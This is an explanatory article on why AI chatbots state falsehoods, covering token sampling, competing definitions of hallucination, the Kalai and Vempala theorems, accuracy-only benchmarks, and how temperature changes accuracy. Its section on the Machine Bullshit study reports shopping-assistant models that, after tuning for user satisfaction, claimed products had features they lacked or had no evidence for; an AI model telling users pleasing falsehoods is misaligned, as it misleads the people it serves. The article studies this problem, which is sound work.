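# Why AI chatbots state falsehoods, and how creativity settings affect their accuracy

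## What does it mean for a chatbot to hallucinate?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary written language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Chatbots sometimes give false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. These usually read just like true answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai is a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper. ChatGPT answered that the dissertation was titled "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated from 2002. Kalai finished it in 2001, under a different title. The other two chatbots also got both the title and the year wrong. ChatGPT's title would suit a thesis in that field, so its wording gives a reader no reason to suspect it.

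### How a chatbot writes

Every chatbot of this kind uses a large language model, which processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. To turn these scores into probabilities, a formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

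Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Saudi Arabia is", and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens are possible: "Riyadh" with a score of 5, "Jeddah" with 3 and "Dammam" with 1. The probabilities come out at about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again to get the next one, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. If the program always picks the top token, this imaginary model names the right city every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it names a wrong city about 13 times in 100. (Temperature, the setting behind many "creativity" controls, makes the probabilities more or less unequal before the draw.)

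No step in this loop checks the sentence against the facts, so any connection between the two has to come from the scores or from text already in the input. Each token also constrains the ones after it. Once the words "is entitled" are on the page, some title has to follow. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about coffee beans. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and defended it, while a reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before answering "coffee beans". The extra steps give the model a chance to drop a bad first guess, but the same token-by-token loop generates them.

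The scores come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The model learns many facts in the process, because giving "Riyadh" a high score in the right places improves its predictions. But it is trained to predict whatever people wrote, including mistakes and fiction.

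Post-training, the second stage, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what people preferred, and people can prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. In another version, the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check for correctness, which works well for mathematics and computer code but is much harder to set up for facts such as the title of someone's dissertation.

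Most chatbots today use retrieval, in which software fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat window, web access and other software. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights; it only gives the model more text to continue from. A page that contains the word "Riyadh" makes "Riyadh" a much more likely next token. The model can still misstate what a page in its input says, or accurately repeat the page's errors.

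### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A dragon in a story the user requested is not a hallucination, because the model is presenting it as fiction. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish hallucination from creativity in much the same way, though they acknowledge a gray zone where people value the inventions.

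The definition also excludes "I don't know", but researchers apply this distinction inconsistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles, drawn from five major conferences. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. This matters when comparing published rates, because a model that often declines to answer can score very badly or very well depending on how the scorers count its refusals.

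Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning shifted. Researchers on machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. It came to mean a claim that is wrong about the world only later, as people began to ask chatbots questions without supplying a document.

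Both senses are still in use. An error of factuality is a mismatch with the world, and an error of faithfulness is a mismatch with the documents the model was working from. Liu and colleagues give the example of an invented news story in which a company, TechCorp, reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary that says TechCorp *exceeded* expectations is unfaithful. But suppose the reporter made a mistake and the true revenue was $2.4 billion. A summary that gives $2.1 billion and a missed target would then be faithful but false, and a test for faithfulness alone would not catch the error.

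A true answer can also count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This is true, but it is a hallucination by the standards of summarization research. They would require every test to specify what it treats as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

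Fabrication is a type of error about the world in which the model invents something that does not exist. Alansari and Luqman contrast an answer that makes Jeddah the capital of Saudi Arabia with one that names "Sarah Collins" as the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022. Jeddah is a real city, and a reader can find the correct capital in any atlas. Sarah Collins's voyage never took place, so there is no record of it to check, and a reader who searches for one will find nothing and may conclude only that the search was poor. In ChatGPT's answer about Kalai, the year was an ordinary error and the title was a fabrication.

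Definitions differ most on statements that are merely unsupported. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", a detail missing from the reference text. They class the addition as a hallucination, though they grant that it may be accurate. Liu and colleagues would label a claim "unknown" if it can't be checked against the chosen reference, and would not automatically count it as a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman's stricter view is probably more sensible for a user who wants a contract or a medical record summarized, because an unsupported addition there does harm even if it happens to be true.

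### The dispute over the name

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". It ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong has not misperceived anything. The word also suggests that a normally sound process has broken down, whereas a chatbot scores and picks tokens in the same way whether its answer is true or false.

Some clinicians and researchers prefer the term "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that more precise metaphors would help specialists and the public understand these systems. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that confabulations in patients are false memories that fill gaps in real ones. They occur most often in conditions with severe memory loss, such as dementia, and the patient does not intend to deceive. Using the term for a chatbot's false statements implies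 that missing knowledge causes them, and suggests that supplying the knowledge would fix the problem.

One difficulty with "confabulation" is that a gap in memory explains only some errors. Another is that researchers have given the word nearly opposite technical meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues reserved it in 2024 for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for a confident wrong answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing and setting they try. The sotorasib error would fall into their other category, "semantic illusion", because the right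 answer does sometimes come out. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. (Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 40 percent of researchers preferred plain "fabrication", but that word does not fit a wrong capital city.)

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both names in 2024 and argued for "bullshit", in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-sounding text. They therefore call its correct answers, as well as its errors, "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also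 requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and they suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce that as well.

Nobody calls a rock a bullshitter, though a rock does not care about truth either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater explain the difference by noting that a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the charge of bullshitting depend on the machine's design rather than its attitudes. *The Polite Liar* (2025) explicitly argues that a system is bullshitting if its reward function takes no account of truth. On this view, false answers result from what developers reward, and the remedy is to reward something else. The charge then becomes a matter of degree, because post-training that rewards checked answers in mathematics does take account of truth in that subject.

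*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how weakly a model's claims are related to its own estimates of what is true. For each statement, the researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model assigned to its being true in a multiple-choice question, and whether the model's answer to the user affirmed the statement (*y* = 1) or denied it (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The index is near 1 when the model's claims have little to do with its probabilities, and near 0 when the claims either follow the probabilities closely or systematically reverse them, which would be lying. A model can therefore make false claims and still have a low index if its probabilities were wrong to begin with, which the paper calls an honest mistake.

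They then had language models play shopping assistants and compared their behavior before and after the models were tuned on human feedback to increase user satisfaction. When Llama-3-8b, a small open model, had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present 20.9 percent of the time before tuning and 84.5 percent after. When its information showed that the feature was absent or unsuitable, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1. The model's internal probabilities had not deteriorated to the same extent, so it still had most of the information, but its answers no longer depended on it.

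These were small models tuned to please shoppers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current chatbots. Before the tuning, the assistants' claims were fairly strongly associated with the facts they had received (0.575, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Afterward, the figure fell to 0.269. The starting figure is some evidence against the claim that everything chatbots say is bullshit, since a system wholly indifferent to truth would have started near zero.

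Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, contends that the argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge also objects on practical grounds that, in universities, talk of bullshit undermines efforts to reduce the harm from students' use of chatbots and obscures what the technology could offer them.

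## Why do chatbots state falsehoods at all?

Some false answers repeat errors in the training text, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a model trained on only true text would still produce falsehoods, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to remove them. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI when it came out in September 2025. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

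Both versions use birthdays as an example. In 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't infer one person's birthday from a million others.

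### From judging statements to writing them

The argument begins with labeling statements as valid or invalid, a task that looks easier than writing them. Half the statements in the test are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labeled valid if its probability is above a cutoff, which the proof sets at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. If a model reproduced the variety of true text and avoided false statements, its probabilities would separate valid statements from errors, and it would do well on the test. So if the test is hard, writing without errors must be hard too.

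The researchers express this as an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of the test the model gets wrong when used as a classifier. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors, so |V|/|E| is tiny when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it rates above the cutoff and their total probability in real text.

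Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One statement is valid and 364 are errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the classifier rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly but rejects the valid statement, so its misclassification rate is one half. No statement lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 percent. For a model that has memorized the date, the misclassification rate is zero and the inequality sets no minimum.

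The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. A false statement that the model rates above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, because half the test consists of errors, all weighted equally. The model generates that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that the model rates too low. A calibrated model must give statements below the cutoff about the same total probability as these valid statements have in real text. Very little of that probability can go to the valid statements, since each receives at most 1/|E| and all of them together at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

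This argument works only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. Pre-training adjusts the model to raise the probability of text that people wrote. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes under such rescaling, so δ should be near zero once the model reaches a minimum of the loss.

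### Facts that appear only once

The inequality grew out of an earlier theorem. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must invent facts of certain kinds at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of such facts that appear only once in its training text. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. People write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text must give them some probability, but one that a model makes up is almost certainly false.

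Facts that appear once matter because of a statistical method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953. Imagine a training set with ten statements of birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give a minor politician's, and the other two concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. Two statements in ten are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. Turing's method uses the same figure as an estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement will concern someone new. (Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.)

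Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, indicate how much is missing from it. The model doesn't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, because it can memorize a birthday from a single mention. But a calibrated model will write about the missing birthdays roughly as often as people do, and without any information about them, it will pick the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

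*Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is a rounded version of the theorem, which subtracts several corrections:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and the inequality holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. With a hundred million birthday statements and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20 percent guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 percent. With one million statements, the guaranteed minimum is less than 8 percent. The minimum can't be much higher than the singleton rate, because the researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at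 most a small sampling term. That model memorizes every answer in the training text and picks at random when the text doesn't contain one.

The earlier theorem covered only models that write without a prompt and never abstain. The 2025 version includes questions and the answer "I don't know", and it shows that models would still state falsehoods even if the training text had no errors and included plenty of examples of people admitting ignorance. Suppose people answer a certain kind of question 70 percent of the time and otherwise say they don't know. A calibrated model will copy those proportions, so it will answer 70 percent of the time even when it has no information, because it has learned how often people abstain but not when it should do so itself.

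Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the theorem explains them poorly. A published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page, publication indexes and other articles, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason why models must invent them. The 2026 paper suggests that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. ChatGPT's false title for Kalai's dissertation probably has the same cause.

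Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test of the theorem. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. Such a model can easily attach one film's director to another film's cast. As they raised the share of records that appeared only once (singletons) from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the output rose almost in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The share of false records can stay below the share of singletons because the models became less well calibrated as singletons increased, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton share.

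The researchers then deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples. This made the models overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by up to 40 percent without reducing accuracy. The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.) These results support the theorem in its own setting, but the experiments used artificial facts, and the researchers controlled how often each one appeared. The web is much messier.

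Neither proof depends on models writing one token at a time, which some researchers blame for hallucination because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala answer that the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so learning to predict tokens and learning to predict whole documents are statistically the same task. They allow that a real network, with limited computation for each token, may still get stuck in such a sentence.

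### What the theorem needs

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions resemble those in the training text. Dropping these assumptions would probably raise the error rate, so they do little to weaken the conclusion. The earlier theorem also assumes that few plausible statements are true and that no unseen fact is far more likely than the others. In some cases, the minimum error rate it guarantees falls to zero. *Innovation* (2026) derives a lower but still positive minimum for some of those cases.

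Calibration is the assumption that matters most. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the inequality. Suppose 10 percent of the valid text consists of "I don't know". The model gives that reply a probability of 1 and everything else 0. As a classifier, it rejects the other 90 percent of the valid text, which is 45 percent of the whole test, and doubling that gives 90 percent. But δ is also 90 percent, because the model says "I don't know" 100 percent of the time and people say it only 10 percent of the time. The two 90 percent figures cancel, so the inequality sets no minimum error rate. Pre-training would never produce such a model, because it would predict ordinary text very badly.

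*Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pre-training. As an example of a system that doesn't hallucinate, it describes a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could produce a more useful model that avoids hallucinating in the same way. Post-training also changes a model's calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterward.

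In the theorem, calibration means how closely a model's output matches the text that people write. In most other research on chatbots, it means how accurately a model estimates its own chance of being right. A model that abstains whenever it lacks an answer matches human text poorly but may still estimate its chances accurately, so the theorem is not an argument for poor calibration in the usual sense.

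So the theorem does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. Part of it is fairly obvious, since a model can't know an arbitrary fact it never saw. The less obvious part is that training a model to predict text pushes it to make claims about such facts anyway, at a rate one can estimate from the training data.

### Causes outside the singleton theorem

The simplest of the other causes is false training text, such as web pages that spread misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training reduces the resulting errors. Text that was true when written, such as a sentence naming the holder of an office, may also be out of date by the time a user asks, and the training data doesn't cover events after it ends.

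A model can state a falsehood when it does not do the reasoning needed to work out the answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably counted correctly. The error is not caused by the rarity of a fact, since the question contains every letter.

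The broader inequality still covers such cases, because a model that represents a problem badly will also classify answers to it badly. An extreme example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it used only the words "out of" to predict the next word. Its prediction was therefore the same for both sentences, so it had to be wrong at least half the time across the two about whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. A modern model uses far more of the preceding text and avoids this mistake.

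More reasoning does not always help. No known method can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key in a reasonable time, so a model that offers a decryption is almost certainly guessing. Unusual questions also cause errors. Some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, possibly because the question is rare in their training text. Questions about invented people or things are even harder because they may have no true answer.

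### Why tuning leaves the fault in place

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that they have too little reason to do so, because most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In an example from OpenAI's summary of the paper, a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses looks better. Under this scoring, some guess always has a better chance of earning a point than abstaining does, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

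The researchers checked ten influential benchmarks, standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

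A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it states falsehoods, because the score doesn't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

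Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with an added instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2, but its errors rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. About 43 percent of the answers it gave without the instruction were right, compared with only about one in ten of the extra answers it gave when told to guess. So it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly, and grading on accuracy alone penalized it for that.

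Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods, data and designs, so the scores affect a model's weights indirectly. To see how choosing by score affects a method that reduces hallucination, the researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows accuracy and a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions.

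| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Net score without the check | Net score with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score. A developer would reject it if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they counted errors against the model. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. Other pressures can also increase false claims. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied began to make many more after they were tuned for user satisfaction, with no benchmark involved.

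A model that searches the web will need to guess less often, but when the search finds nothing useful, simple right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing.

### A scoring rule with a stated threshold

The researchers propose to keep the existing benchmarks and change how they award points. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 makes it 3, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

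With these penalties, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*. An answer's expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain and take 0. An answer with an 80 percent chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. Under plain grading, the first answer would have an expected score of 0.6 points and abstaining would score 0, so guessing would always be the better choice.

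Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. The researchers propose an open rubric, in which the question itself states the penalty so that the model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, the size the test's designer happened to choose might determine whether the test favors a model that guesses often or one that rarely does. Stating the penalty means that a single model could in principle do best whatever its size, by guessing when it is low and holding back when it is high.

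The 2026 experiment included this arrangement. With the rule in the prompt, the consistency check improved the results at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers changed the procedure for that case. The model could not abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers, which naturally gives better results than a single attempt.

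### Do models follow the rule?

Stating a penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model can only abstain well if it has some estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a similar rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is fairly optimistic that models can make this estimate, because it can take much less computation than answering correctly. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a small model with no Māori, which can simply abstain, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

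Some evidence suggests that models have a usable estimate of how likely their answers are to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's internal confidence in its answers and then gave it the option to abstain. Confidence predicted whether it abstained, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other factor compared, including the question's difficulty.

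Models have more trouble applying a threshold to that estimate. The four leading models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

Small models did worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on short trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored below a model that always abstains. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but on average they abstained 5.5 percentage points less.

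Moon then added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with the new line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point, so the models were responding to the wording of the request and not to the number. One of them, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions at some thresholds, although it got about a third of those right when it had to answer.

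The models' poor ability to judge whether their answers are correct can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond when given the probability, but when they answered questions without it, a higher threshold hardly changed how often they abstained.

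None of this refutes the argument about incentives, because developers had not trained these models under the proposed rule. It does suggest that adding a sentence to existing tests would not be enough to make current models behave well, at least small ones. Training a model to follow whatever threshold it is given has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier groups that had difficulty with this. One blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once, and the other argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk.

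Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. The model would then have to judge how much an error matters, and a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry. Their rule also has only three categories of response, with no separate one for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1982, but please check", which are often the most useful.

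## What do temperature and other creativity settings change?

A model learns in training to score the possible next tokens. The program then turns those scores into probabilities, which temperature adjusts, and draws a token. Temperature only changes how often the less likely tokens end up in the answer, whether they make it true or false, so it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

### The formula

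The program divides every logit (a token's raw score) by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of one token, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between the logits, and higher temperatures narrow them. In the earlier example, "Riyadh", "Jeddah" and "Dammam" had logits of 5, 3 and 1, which gave "Riyadh" a probability of 86.7 percent. That probability rises to 98.2 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 66.5 percent at a temperature of 2.

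Anyone who knows the probabilities at a temperature of 1 can find those at another temperature, T, by raising each one to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first step means squaring the probabilities, and at 2 it means taking their square roots.

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so programs instead always take the most likely token (greedy decoding). At very high temperatures, all tokens become almost equally likely, but their ranking from most to least likely is the same at every temperature.

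People usually use low temperatures for factual work and higher ones for fiction. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) gives typical ranges of 0.1 to 0.5 for scientific uses, to reduce hallucinations, and 0.7 to 1.0 for creative writing. Even the creative range stops at 1, so it does not make unlikely tokens more common than the model's own probabilities would.

### When a higher temperature hurts and when it helps

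Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and each possible answer is a single token. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 70 percent, "Sydney" 20 percent and "Melbourne" 10 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and then rescales them to add up to 1, so "Canberra" gets 0.49/0.54, or about 91 percent. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots instead, which are about 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32, so "Canberra" gets about 52 percent after rescaling. In this example, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

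Now suppose a different model has learned the common error that Sydney is Australia's capital. It assigns probabilities of 60 percent to "Sydney", 30 percent to "Canberra" and 10 percent to "Melbourne". At a temperature of zero it answers "Sydney" every time. Raising the temperature makes the right answer more likely, about 20 percent at 0.5 and 33 percent at 2, but the model is still wrong most of the time.

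Most tokens in an answer have far more than two alternatives. Suppose one good token has a probability of 90 percent, and 1,000 bad tokens share the remaining 10 percent, so that each has 0.01 percent. A temperature of 2 weights each token by the square root of its probability. The good token's weight is about 0.95, and the bad tokens' weights are 0.01 each, or 10 in total. The good token's probability therefore falls to 0.95/10.95, or about 9 percent. It is still about 95 times as likely as any single bad token, but the program will usually draw one of the bad ones.

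This table shows the chance of drawing the right token in each example.

| Temperature | Model that ranks "Canberra" first | Model that ranks "Sydney" first | One good token, 1,000 bad ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 52% | 33% | 9% |

With only three possible answers, the top answer's probability can never fall below a third, however high the temperature. With 1,001 possible tokens, it can fall to about 0.1 percent, and real vocabularies are much larger, which is why very high temperatures do so much damage. At ordinary settings, the effect on a short factual answer depends mostly on whether the model's top answer is right. Across a set of questions where the top answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy partly cancel.

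### How small risks add up

A long answer gives the program many chances to draw a bad token. If each token has probability *r* of being bad and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one bad token in an answer of *n* tokens is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose that at every step 1,000 bad tokens share a probability of 0.1 percent. Over an answer of 500 tokens, roughly a page, the chance of drawing at least one is about 39 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts the risk at each step to about three in a million, and the risk for the whole answer to little more than one in a thousand. Raising it to 1.5 increases the risk at each step to about 9 percent, so the first ten tokens are more likely than not to include a bad one.

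Real answers don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Some tokens are almost certain, while others have many acceptable alternatives, and a badly chosen word doesn't always make a statement false. The draws also aren't independent. The model computes each token from the text so far, so one nonsensical word makes further nonsense more likely.

A recent experiment shows how suddenly this can happen. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At each step they recorded the highest-scoring tokens, 100 at the two lower temperatures and 200 at the highest. The program never drew a token from outside the recorded list at 0.3, but it did so in 0.09 percent of steps at 0.8 and 88.4 percent at 1.5.

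The paper gives a milder figure for the damage. It estimates that at a temperature of 1.5, about 13 percent of the probability fell outside the set of tokens that had made up 90 percent of the model's original probability at each step. But this estimate uses only the recorded tokens, and the program drew most of its tokens from outside them, so the real share must have been much larger.

### Cutting off the tail

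Several other settings limit the damage by removing unlikely tokens. The program then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1 before drawing one at random.

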